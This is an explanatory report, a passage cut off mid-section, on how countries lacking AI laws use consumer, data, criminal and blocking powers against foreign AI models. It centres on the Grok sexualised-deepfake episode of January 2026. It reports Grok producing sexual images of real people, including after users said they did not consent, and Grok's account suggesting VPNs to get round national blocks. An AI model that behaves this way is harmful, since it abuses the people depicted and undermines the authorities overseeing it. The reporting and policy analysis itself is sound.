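# How countries without an AI law respond to harm from foreign AI models

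## Legal tools available without an AI law

Most of the AI models that people use every day come from a small number of companies, chiefly in the United States and China. A foreign-deployed model is one that a company offers to people in another country, for example through a website, an app or a feature inside a social network. Some of these models have produced sexual images of real people at users' request, and companies have trained some on personal posts without asking. Many countries where these harms occur have no AI-specific law, meaning a binding statute written specifically to govern AI systems, so authorities and victims rely on older laws. Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have all had to do this. Their leverage, or ability to make a foreign company change its conduct, has varied widely.

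An AI developer and the people its model harms can be in different countries because a company can offer a model abroad without setting up there. A data centre on another continent can answer a request from a user in Nairobi, and the company may have no office, employee or bank account in Kenya. Staff at its headquarters decided what to train the model on, which requests it should refuse and when to release it, so the documents and engineers that could explain a failure are also abroad. Downloadable models can put another company between the developer and the victim. According to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026), Kenya's own AI sector consists largely of startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. If one of their products fails, a Kenyan authority can reach the startup, but the developer of the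 underlying model may never have dealt with anyone in Kenya.

Fraud, breach of privacy and the supply of a defective service remain unlawful when software is involved, even in countries with no AI regulator. These countries lack an office with the power to examine a model before release, demand test results or refuse permission. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would have partly filled this gap by creating an AI Commissioner to register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints, and a separate authority to set standards and run supervised trials. Where no such office exists, a public body usually learns of a problem when somebody complains.

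Observers disagree about how well existing laws can deal with harm from AI. Godwin Agaba Ochube, in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), argues that Nigeria's data protection act covers what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it, so profiling and discriminatory outcomes mostly fall outside the act. Trajano (2026) is more hopeful, and argues in *Grok* that regulators can take targeted action against clearly identified risks without waiting for a comprehensive framework. That commentary covers the weeks in January 2026 when Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual images. Both may be right, since they have different harms in mind. People often find out when a photo of them has been altered to undress them, but loan applicants seldom learn that a model scored them unfairly, so they don't complain.

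### AI bills in the eight countries

Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by their risk to human life and fundamental rights and sets different rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, held 12 public hearings on it between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the rapporteur was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*) and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals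 attached (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). A separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, including human review of automated decisions, had cleared one Chamber committee in June (TeleSíntese, 2026, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*).

In October 2026 the technology committee of Kenya's Senate rejected an AI bill, objecting that its fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. According to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026), the committee recommended in December that the Senate not proceed and that legislation wait for a national policy. The bill set fines of up to 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or a percentage of annual turnover, and prison terms of up to two years for offences that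 included harmful deepfakes. The fixed fine would be negligible for a large foreign developer, though a percentage of its turnover might not be. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described the government's pursuit of a tighter cybercrime law alongside an AI bill. The cybercrime law does not depend on the Senate committee.

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill combines AI rules with provisions on electronic transactions and digital government. It would sort AI systems into four or five categories with different requirements for deployment, its sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, said in THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). The bill passed its second reading in the Senate on 8 July 2025 (News Express, *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance*, 2025) and went to a joint public hearing that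 November (Media Rights Agenda, *NASS Holds Public Hearing on National Digital Economy, e-Governance Bill 2025*). By June 2026 the Senate was close to passing it, according to NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure*. On 9 July, Salisu said that it was at third reading and would become law within weeks.

The table gives the latest dated stage for each country. For the five countries whose legislatures have moved less, that stage is their position at the start of 2026.

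| Country | AI bill or law | Stage | Who acts meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023, a risk-based framework | Passed the Senate in December 2024; before the Chamber on 1 October 2026, per Senado Notícias | ANPD (data protection), consumer agencies, prosecutors, courts |
| Mexico | Several initiatives in Congress | None enacted at the start of 2026 | Prosecutors; the federal anti-corruption ministry for personal data |
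| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Committee advised the Senate not to proceed, per Whitehead on 4 December 2026 | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, courts |
| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill, with AI rules | Third reading on 9 July 2026, per THISDAY | Nigeria Data Protection Commission; Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission |
| India | No government bill; non-binding guidelines of November 2025 | The guidelines rely on existing laws | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
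| Indonesia | Draft presidential regulations on AI | Unsigned at the start of 2026 | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs |
| Malaysia | AI governance bill in preparation | Government drafting at the start of 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Commission |
| Philippines | Several bills in Congress | None enacted at the start of 2026 | Department of Information and Communications Technology |

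### The tools

Consumer law requires suppliers to make their services reasonably safe and to describe them honestly. Brazilian courts apply the country's 1990 Consumer Defence Code to free online services, and the code treats anyone harmed in an accident caused by a defective service as a consumer, even if they never used the service. The national consumer secretariat, Senacon, and state agencies known as Procons enforce the code and can fine suppliers and suspend their services. In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission enforces consumer law under a 2018 act that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's yearly turnover.

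The photographs, posts and chats that a model takes in are often personal data. Data protection law allows a company to use them only on a recognised legal ground, such as consent, and for a stated purpose. A public body, the data protection authority, enforces this law. In Brazil this is the ANPD, which since 2026 has also enforced child-protection and platform rules online. The ANPD can impose a preventive measure, a provisional order that stops a practice before the authority has decided whether it broke the law. For a product that changes monthly, this probably matters more than any later fine. Brazilian data protection fines are capped at 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. Kenya's are capped at 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. Some laws also have gaps, such as India's Digital Personal Data Protection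 Act, 2023, which does not cover data that people have made public themselves and so would exclude many profile pictures.

Some child-protection statutes impose a duty of care, which requires companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm before anyone complains. This makes them closer to AI regulation than the other legal tools in this section. Brazil's newest child-protection statute imposes such a duty. The ANPD, the country's data protection authority, enforces it, and a court can ban the service as a last resort. The Philippines relies on criminal penalties. Its 2022 law on online sexual abuse of children covers computer-generated images of a person made to look like a child. Police and prosecutors enforce the law, and the gravest offences carry life imprisonment.

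Adults have to rely on the general criminal law, which applies to users as well as companies and whose strongest penalty is prison. Since 2018, Brazil's penal code has set a penalty of six months to a year of detention for editing a photograph, video or recording to place a person in an intimate sexual scene. This wording closely fits sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, videos or audio files that show a real person in a sexual way. In practice, prosecutors pursue the user who requested the image, who lives in the country, because the company's executives live abroad and Brazilian law holds companies themselves criminally liable only for environmental offences.

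A platform decree is a rule for online services that the executive or another public body makes under an existing statute. Such decrees typically require services to register with a ministry, name a local contact and remove certain content within hours. Indonesia's 2020 ministerial regulation requires both local and foreign services to take down prohibited material within 24 hours of an order, or four hours in urgent cases, and the ministry can block those that refuse. Brazil issued two platform decrees in 2026. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that the electoral court's rules on AI in campaigns were already binding on companies while Congress postponed its vote on an AI law. Governments like decrees because they are quick to issue, but a decree cannot go further than the statute it is based on, and a company can ask a court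 to annul it on that ground.

A blocking order is an official instruction to internet providers to cut off a service in the country. It binds local providers, which comply because they need their licences, and doesn't require the foreign company to do anything. Depending on the country, the order comes from a ministry, a communications regulator or a court. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had used such powers against pornography, gambling and illegal sales for years before 2026, and Trajano credits that experience for how quickly they acted against Grok. A block also cuts off people who used the service harmlessly, while determined users find a way round it. A company threatened with an order may instead choose geoblocking, which means switching off a feature itself for users in certain countries.

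Victims can bring a civil suit for breach of privacy, dignity or a statutory right without involving a government agency, and the judge can award damages or order the company to stop. In Brazil, a judge can back the order with a fine for each day the company fails to comply, and prosecutors, public defenders and associations can sue on behalf of many victims. Elsewhere, the claimant usually has to pay for the case and wait for a ruling.

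Companies answer many of these claims by invoking intermediary immunity, which protects an online service from liability for what its users post. Legislators created it so that a forum or social network would not have to check every message in advance. It usually comes with conditions. Under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000, for example, a service loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful material after a proper order. Immunity is harder to apply when a chatbot makes a nude image of someone at a user's request. The victim can argue that the image is the company's own product and that immunity never applied to it. The company can reply that its model is a tool, like a photo editor, and that the user is the author. The victim's argument seems stronger, because a photo editor does not supply the naked body, but a judge would have to apply statutes whose drafters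 did not have such a product in mind. If the company wins, victims are left to report copies one at a time.

### How a law reaches a company abroad

It is easier to write a law that covers foreign companies than to enforce it against them. Brazil's data protection law applies to any company that offers services to people in Brazil, wherever its headquarters are. Kenya's and Nigeria's apply to foreign companies that process the data of people in those countries, and Nigeria's pending bill would cover service providers established inside or outside Nigeria. By contrast, Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act covers a company with no Malaysian establishment only if the company uses equipment in Malaysia to process data, so it may not cover a chatbot that runs entirely on foreign servers.

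Enforcement is easier where the company has a local subsidiary. Brazilian law lets the data protection authority (ANPD) serve notices on a foreign company through its branch or office in Brazil, so the company cannot claim it never received them. But a subsidiary often only sells advertising, and its lawyers tend to argue that the parent runs the service and the local firm has no control over it.

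Some countries require companies to appoint a legal representative. Under India's 2021 rules, social media services with more than five million registered users in the country must appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally prosecuted. This gives the government someone to summon. It also puts an employee at risk for decisions made abroad, which is one reason companies resist the requirement.

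A court needs assets it can seize to force a foreign company to pay a fine. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and named no representative. To cover X's unpaid fines, the court froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. The court lifted the block in October, after X appointed a representative and the fines were collected. A chatbot company with no office, advertising business or sister company in the country would have no such assets to freeze.

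### One complaint, five questions

Suppose a man in Nairobi gives a foreign chatbot a colleague's profile photograph and asks it to make a nude image of her. It does, and he posts the image on a social network owned by the chatbot's company. The company has users in Kenya but no office there. The woman wants the image removed and the chatbot prevented from making another.

1. Which law did someone break? Her photograph is personal data, so the Data Protection Act, 2019 applies, and she consented to nothing. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018 punishes the distribution of intimate images with up to two years in prison. Its wording suits real photographs better than synthetic ones, and it targets distribution. Had the man kept the picture to himself, the criminal case would be much weaker.

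2. Who broke it? The man did, by posting the picture. The company arguably did too, when its model processed her photograph and produced a new one. Its lawyers would say that the man chose the photograph and the purpose, which would make the company a mere processor of data on his behalf. As owner of the social network it would also claim intermediary immunity for the post. That second defence has nothing to do with the making of the image, and her lawyer should keep the two apart.

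3. Who can act? The police can investigate the man. The Data Protection Commissioner can take her complaint and has 90 days to conclude it. She can also petition the High Court directly, because Kenya's constitution protects privacy and dignity.

4. What can they order? The Commissioner can issue an enforcement notice requiring the company to put things right, and must allow at least 21 days for it. By then the picture may have gone round her whole office. The High Court can move faster with a temporary order, and it can award compensation. None of them can inspect the model or require the company to test its next version before release.

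5. What follows if the company ignores the order? Ignoring an enforcement notice is an offence, with a fine of up to 5 million shillings or two years in prison, but there is nobody in Kenya to charge and nothing to seize. Collecting abroad is hard as well: the uniform acts that most US states follow on foreign money judgments leave out fines and penalties. An award of damages to the woman would stand a better chance there, if she could afford American lawyers. What remains is a block. Amendments of 2025 allow Kenya's cybercrime committee to have websites and applications made inaccessible for promoting unlawful activities, and a general-purpose chatbot would have strong grounds to contest that description.

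Most likely, the man will face charges and the company will remove the post under its own rules when she reports it, but the chatbot will keep accepting photographs. If the company had a Nairobi subsidiary with advertising income, the fifth answer would change, because a judge could attach that money until the company complied.

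## Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines: blocking Grok

Late in December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and it complied. xAI had launched an image generator for Grok the previous summer, with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). On X these tools were free up to a daily limit, and Grok's account there answered requests in public. A user could humiliate a colleague without money or skill, and the colleague's friends could see the image in the replies to her own post.

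Sexualised deepfakes often involve two companies, one that supplies the tool and one that hosts the picture, and each can blame the other. Here Elon Musk controlled both xAI, which built the model, and X Corp, which ran the network, and Grok's account posted the pictures. X could therefore hardly claim that it was only hosting other people's pictures.

### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced just over 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. They classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The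 sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. CCDH scaled these counts up to 4.6 million images to get its estimates.

The sample is large enough that sampling error has little effect on the estimate of 3 million. The estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors probably matter more, because the ages of synthetic people had to be guessed. It is also impossible to tell from the images alone how many of the people in them were real or had agreed to the picture.

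The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok made in nine days were sexualized images of women. The Times ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Its total is lower than the CCDH's partly because it covers only women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them and someone who looked 18 or younger in 2%. The 2% is about four times the CCDH's share, but it includes young people in ordinary clothes.

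Separately from this sampling, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse imagery, found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that seemed to come from Grok. Removal was slow, with 29% of the images of children in the CCDH's sample still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Reuters tested Grok after X announced restrictions in mid-January. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and told the chatbot that the people shown did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the middle of the month and in 29 of 43 attempts in a later round, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance with so few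 attempts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so preventing such images seems to have been technically possible.

These tests measured what a determined user could get, not how often people were getting it. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a reprint of the Reuters story, noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers. The private chat window was still producing them. X's restrictions had probably spared many women public humiliation, but anyone who wanted an image to share privately could still make one.

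### What X and xAI changed

X's early statements were about its users. Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X promised to delete such content and suspend accounts. Changes to the product came later:

- 9 January: X began to require a paid subscription from anyone who wanted Grok to make or edit images on the network. The standalone Grok app still made pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
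- 14 January: X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to geoblock the creation of such images for all users in places where they are illegal, as Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reported.
- 20 January: X gives this as the date from which it blocked such images worldwide. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use* had already understood the limits on the public Grok account to be global.

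Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that the paywall was a crude measure, since anyone could still buy a month's subscription. The measures of 14 January reportedly did not apply to the separate Grok assistant inside X, and the next morning people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). X is the only source for the change it dates to 20 January, and Reuters still obtained sexualised images in its later round of tests.

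X promised to apply the geoblock where the practice is illegal, which leaves X to decide what each country's law says. This is a particular problem for countries without an AI law. The decision is fairly easy in Britain, which has specific offences for intimate deepfakes. But where the only available law is a general ban on obscene material, X could argue that a picture of a woman in a bikini is legal. By issuing a blocking order, a government at least makes its position clear to the company.

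Larger jurisdictions were also pressing X in those weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of global revenue. On 14 January the British prime minister told Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with UK law, and X's announcement followed, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The European Commission had ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents on Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI shortly before the 14 January announcement. India had given X 72 hours to make changes, and Brazilian authorities sent a recommendation. With so many governments acting, it is unclear from the dates alone which one X was responding to.

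British pressure on X did not necessarily help people in Southeast Asia. Ofcom said when it opened its investigation that the UK's Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. X could therefore satisfy Ofcom without changing anything for users in Kuala Lumpur. On 3 February, Ofcom also acknowledged limits on how far the act covers AI chatbots, so Britain's detailed online safety law did not fully resolve the problem there either.

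### The three blocks

The blocks lasted between five and 22 days.

| Country | Began | Ended | Main law cited | Who ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, on conditions | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, article 9 | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) |
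| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 | National Telecommunications Commission, at the request of the Department of Information and Communications Technology |

### Indonesia

Before the block, Alexander Sabar, the ministry official who oversees online services, warned that Indonesia could block both Grok and X if they did not cooperate. He added that providers and users could face criminal charges under a new penal code, in force since 2 January, whose articles 172 and 407 deal with pornography, ANTARA reported. The ministry blocked Grok without waiting for a prosecution. As Ashri (2026) explained in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia*, it relied on article 9 of its 2020 platform decree, which requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material.

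Because the rule uses the word "facilitate", an operator arguably breaks it if its chatbot makes sexualised deepfakes easy to produce, regardless of who counts as their author. The ministry could therefore avoid the dispute over intermediary immunity.

Communications minister Meutya Hafid announced the block on a Saturday and asked X to come and explain itself. She did not say which Grok services the order covered or how long it would last. The ministry had already fined X in September 2025, and by the third warning letter on 8 October the company had neither paid nor officially replied (VOI, *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines*, 2025). When a reporter asked xAI about the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, the company emailed back only "Legacy Media Lies" (Ang, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, 2026).

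X was more polite to the ministry. It sent Hafid a plan that included stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and an incident-response procedure. In a 31 January statement quoted in Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026), Sabar said that access would return based on this commitment and that the ministry would continuously test X's measures. Access began to return the next day, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026). Sabar said the ministry would cut access again if it found further violations.

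### Malaysia

Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, left the fullest record of its dealings with X Corp and xAI. It sent them notices on 3 and 8 January, requiring technical and moderation safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law. X Corp's answers, on 7 and 9 January, relied mainly on users to report bad content, according to *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026). The MCMC found that this did not address risks from how the tool was designed and operated, and ordered the restriction of Grok on 11 January.

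X and the MCMC disagreed about when a safeguard should work. A reporting button helps after someone has made the image and others have seen it, whereas the MCMC wanted Grok to refuse to make it. That amounts to a duty of care, and section 233 of the 1998 act is an unusual basis for one, since it punishes people who send obscene or grossly offensive material over a network. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil therefore also cited the newer Online Safety Act, which had been in force only since 1 January, as Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026) reported on 13 January. He said the block would last until X complied.

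On the same day, the MCMC announced that it had appointed solicitors to take X Corp and xAI to court. It argued that the companies could be liable even though users had requested the images, because the companies kept control of the tool, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). A ruling would have been valuable well beyond Malaysia, as courts in most countries have yet to decide whether a chatbot's maker can avoid liability for content its users request.

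The MCMC chose to negotiate before any ruling. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that officials met X's representatives on 21 January, X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place, and the regulator restored access two days later. In making the decision, the MCMC considered X's explanations and what it called "initial confirmation".

### The Philippines

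The Philippine government had no recorded local case involving Grok when it ordered the block, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). Henry Aguda, the secretary of information and communications technology, said that the president had told his department to act ahead of potential public harm. On 16 January, the department asked the telecommunications commission to have Grok blocked within 24 hours, and the commission agreed in less than a day.

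By then X had announced its restrictions of 14 January. Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the cybercrime centre under Aguda's department, said the pledge would not affect the block, according to Newswav's *PH plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. X had contacted the department to offer corrective measures, and the department replied that it wanted enforceable actions, not only assurances.

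The Philippines blocked Grok quickly, but on a weak legal basis. The Cybercrime Prevention Act punishes cybersex and child sexual abuse material and no longer includes a working power to block. Section 19 had let the justice department cut off access to data that appeared to be unlawful, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2014 for violating free expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The 2026 order to internet providers therefore relied on the telecommunications commission's authority over the companies it licenses. Officials also cited the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*, although a 2022 law on online sexual abuse of children had replaced it. xAI might have had a reasonable case in court, but it chose to negotiate, and the block ended after five days.

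Aguda described the bargain as "if you protect the Philippines, we'll unblock that", and added that xAI could then use the country as a reference elsewhere, according to Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. Paraiso said xAI agreed in return to strip the local version of Grok of the image-manipulation features that enable deepfakes and to exclude all pornography from it, as DZRH's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* reported. This was the most specific promise any of the three governments obtained, because someone could test it by opening the Philippine version and looking for the feature.

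The Philippines ended its block on 21 January, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Some accounts give 23 January, the day Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) reported the reopening and Malaysia lifted its own restriction. When the cybercrime centre announced its decision to lift the block, it still expected to settle the terms and timing at a formal meeting with xAI, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

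### What the blocks reached

Aguda told reporters that his department could not block Grok itself, because every internet provider would have to carry out the block. A provider can do this fairly easily for a website with its own domain name. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reported that customers of Globe, a large Philippine provider, who tried to open grok.com saw a browser warning about a security certificate that belonged to a Globe page named "forbiddenaccess". The same error had appeared when Philippine providers blocked unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges.

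That warning probably means that Globe interfered with the lookup that turns a website's name into a numerical address. The browser would then have reached a Globe server instead of grok.com and stopped loading the page. People can often get round this type of block by choosing a foreign lookup service in their phone's settings. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another country, also gets past most stricter blocks. After the first two national blocks, Grok's account on X apologised for the inconvenience and suggested that a VPN might help, according to Fortune's *Indonesia, Malaysia temporarily block Grok* (2026).

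Grok is harder to block inside X. The traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see that a phone is connected to X but can't tell which messages are meant for the chatbot. Unless X sends those messages through a separate address, the provider has to block all of X to block Grok. Indonesia had threatened to do that, but none of the three governments did. Fahmi said Malaysia was restricting only Grok, not X.

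Reports from users were therefore mixed. In the Philippines, BitPinas found that Grok was still available on X after grok.com became inaccessible, but it also reported that some users of the X mobile app got an error when they opened the chatbot. In Indonesia, the newspaper Kompas opened Grok on both grok.com and X on the morning of 12 January, two days after the announcement, and got answers to ordinary questions. Free users could not make or edit images because X had limited those features to paying users. Some Indonesian users complained that direct messages and comments on X had stopped working, which may have been an accidental effect of the block.

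Keeping X open also limited how much the block could help victims. Blocking the chatbot did not remove pictures it had already posted on X. A user in another country could still alter a photograph of a woman in Manila, and people in Manila could still see the result. The block made it harder for her classmates or colleagues to make new pictures with Grok, but they could use other tools. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who heads the Indonesian anti-hoax group Mafindo, supported the block but wanted the ministry to extend it to the 19 "nudification" apps that University of Florida researchers had identified. Months before the surge in Grok images, a student in Central Java had made pornographic deepfakes of fellow students, some of whom stayed away from campus for a time.

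### Promises and checks

All three governments restored access based largely on the company's assurances. The MCMC relied on X's confirmation, and Indonesia's ministry called X's letter a basis for evaluation. The Philippine department relied on information from xAI. Paraiso said officials had checked the safeguards and were satisfied, but he did not describe the check. The department also cited an inter-agency technical assessment but did not publish the results.

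In the later round of Reuters' tests, nine reporters made 43 attempts, and Grok produced sexualised images in two thirds of them. A ministry could have run a test of that size from inside its own country in an afternoon before telling providers to restore access. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results do not show how Grok would have responded to a user in Manila, where xAI had promised a reduced version. They do suggest that a general assurance about improved safeguards deserved little trust in January 2026.

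Each government promised to keep watching, but none of their announcements included a test that Grok had to pass, a date for another inspection or a commitment to publish findings, and none of the three seems to have published any since. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026) lists the Philippine investigation as concluded on the day the block ended. Its *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) lists Malaysia's investigation as still open but records no event after the block was lifted on 23 January. In practice, a woman in any of these countries could find out whether the promises held only by waiting to see whether someone used Grok to abuse her.

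### The censorship objection

Musk called the blocking of Grok or X an attempt to censor free speech. He also asked why critics had singled out Grok when Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT could put people in bikinis too. When Kompas tested both, ChatGPT raised objections to the edit and Gemini carried it out. Musk had a point about swimwear edits in general, but both companies' systems refused when Reuters reporters told them that the people in the photographs did not consent, and neither company was publishing such images by the million on a social network.

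Hafid called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' safety, in a statement carried by Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Malaysia's regulator called its order preventive and proportionate. Alfons Tanujaya, an Indonesian security expert, asked who would bear the mental and moral damage if the government left a dangerous service open, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Trajano rejects the idea that religious conservatism explains the blocks, because other religious societies faced the same harm and did not take similar action. However, she worries that national bans will push the material into less regulated parts of the internet and leave people unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest.

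The free-speech argument is a weak defence of the images, because undressing a private person without consent adds almost nothing to public debate and can do her serious harm. It is a stronger objection to blocking, which takes away a whole chatbot to stop one feature. An order to switch off only image editing would be narrower, but only the company can carry it out, and X had answered Malaysia's request for safeguards by pointing to its reporting system. That makes the Malaysian block easier to defend than the Philippine one, which came just after X had announced new restrictions and with no local case on record.

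The laws are also worryingly broad. Section 233 covers material that is merely "grossly offensive", and Indonesia's regulation also prohibits content that unsettles the public and disturbs public order, which could describe a lot of political speech. A ministry that can block a chatbot over a weekend because of sexual deepfakes could use the same article to block one for unwelcome answers about the president, without first getting a court's approval.

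## India: threatening X's legal immunity over Grok

India threatened X's legal immunity instead of blocking Grok. On 2 January 2026, eight days before Indonesia announced its block, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote to X and questioned the company's intermediary immunity. That immunity covers every post on the network, so X had much more at stake than Grok.

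### What X stood to lose

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 grants this immunity only to an "intermediary" that does not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents. The intermediary must also follow the government's due diligence rules, chiefly the IT Rules, 2021, which regulate online platforms. It loses the immunity if it helps someone break the law or ignores an official notice to remove unlawful material.

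A judge decides whether a service met the conditions for immunity, and only when somebody prosecutes or sues it. MeitY therefore cannot cancel the immunity by letter, but X risked losing its main defence in later cases. Under the act, publishing sexually explicit material online carries up to five years in prison on a first conviction, and managers can be liable for their company's offence. It is unsettled whether one breach of due diligence exposes a service to liability for all its posts or only for the unlawful one, so a network that carries millions of posts it has never read has good reason to avoid a court ruling on the question.

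In 2021, when X was still called Twitter, the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost its immunity because it had not appointed the resident officers that new rules required. Police in Uttar Pradesh had already summoned the head of its Indian business over a video users had shared. Twitter appointed the officers that August.

### The letter and X's reply

MeitY addressed its 2026 letter to one of those officers, X's chief compliance officer in India, according to ANI's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. The ministry accused X of neglecting its due diligence duties and gave the company 72 hours to report what it had done to stop people making and sharing obscene images with Grok. The deadline was Monday 5 January, The Wire (2026) reported. X also had to remove the existing material at once, enforce its own policies against users, and review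 Grok's technology and governance, according to Storyboard18 (2026). IANS's *Centre cracks down on X over AI-driven obscene, nude & indecent content* quotes the ministry's warning of "strict legal consequences" for the platform, its responsible officers and offending users.

X asked for more time, government sources said, and the ministry moved the deadline to 7 January. The ministry then found X's reply inadequate and asked what X had removed and how the company would prevent a repeat. On 11 January, government sources said X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

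This account of X's concession comes from unnamed officials, who had an interest in showing that X had given way. The removals were also small. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the number of sexualised images at 3 million. If only 1% of them showed people in India, that would be 30,000, more than eight times the number X blocked.

Deleting accounts punishes users but does not change the tool. The officials said that X had also added measures to prevent new images, but did not describe them. India's letter came before the British and European demands, so it may have contributed to the restrictions that X announced on 9 and 14 January, but several governments were pressing the company by then. The ministry does not seem to have acted on its threat, or to have published X's report or the review of Grok.

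### Does the immunity fit Grok's own images?

Suppose a user replies to a woman's photograph on X and asks Grok to undress her. The user wrote the request, so section 79 protects X from liability for hosting it, as long as X meets the section's conditions. If the user later downloads the picture Grok made and posts it from his own account, X is again hosting someone else's post.

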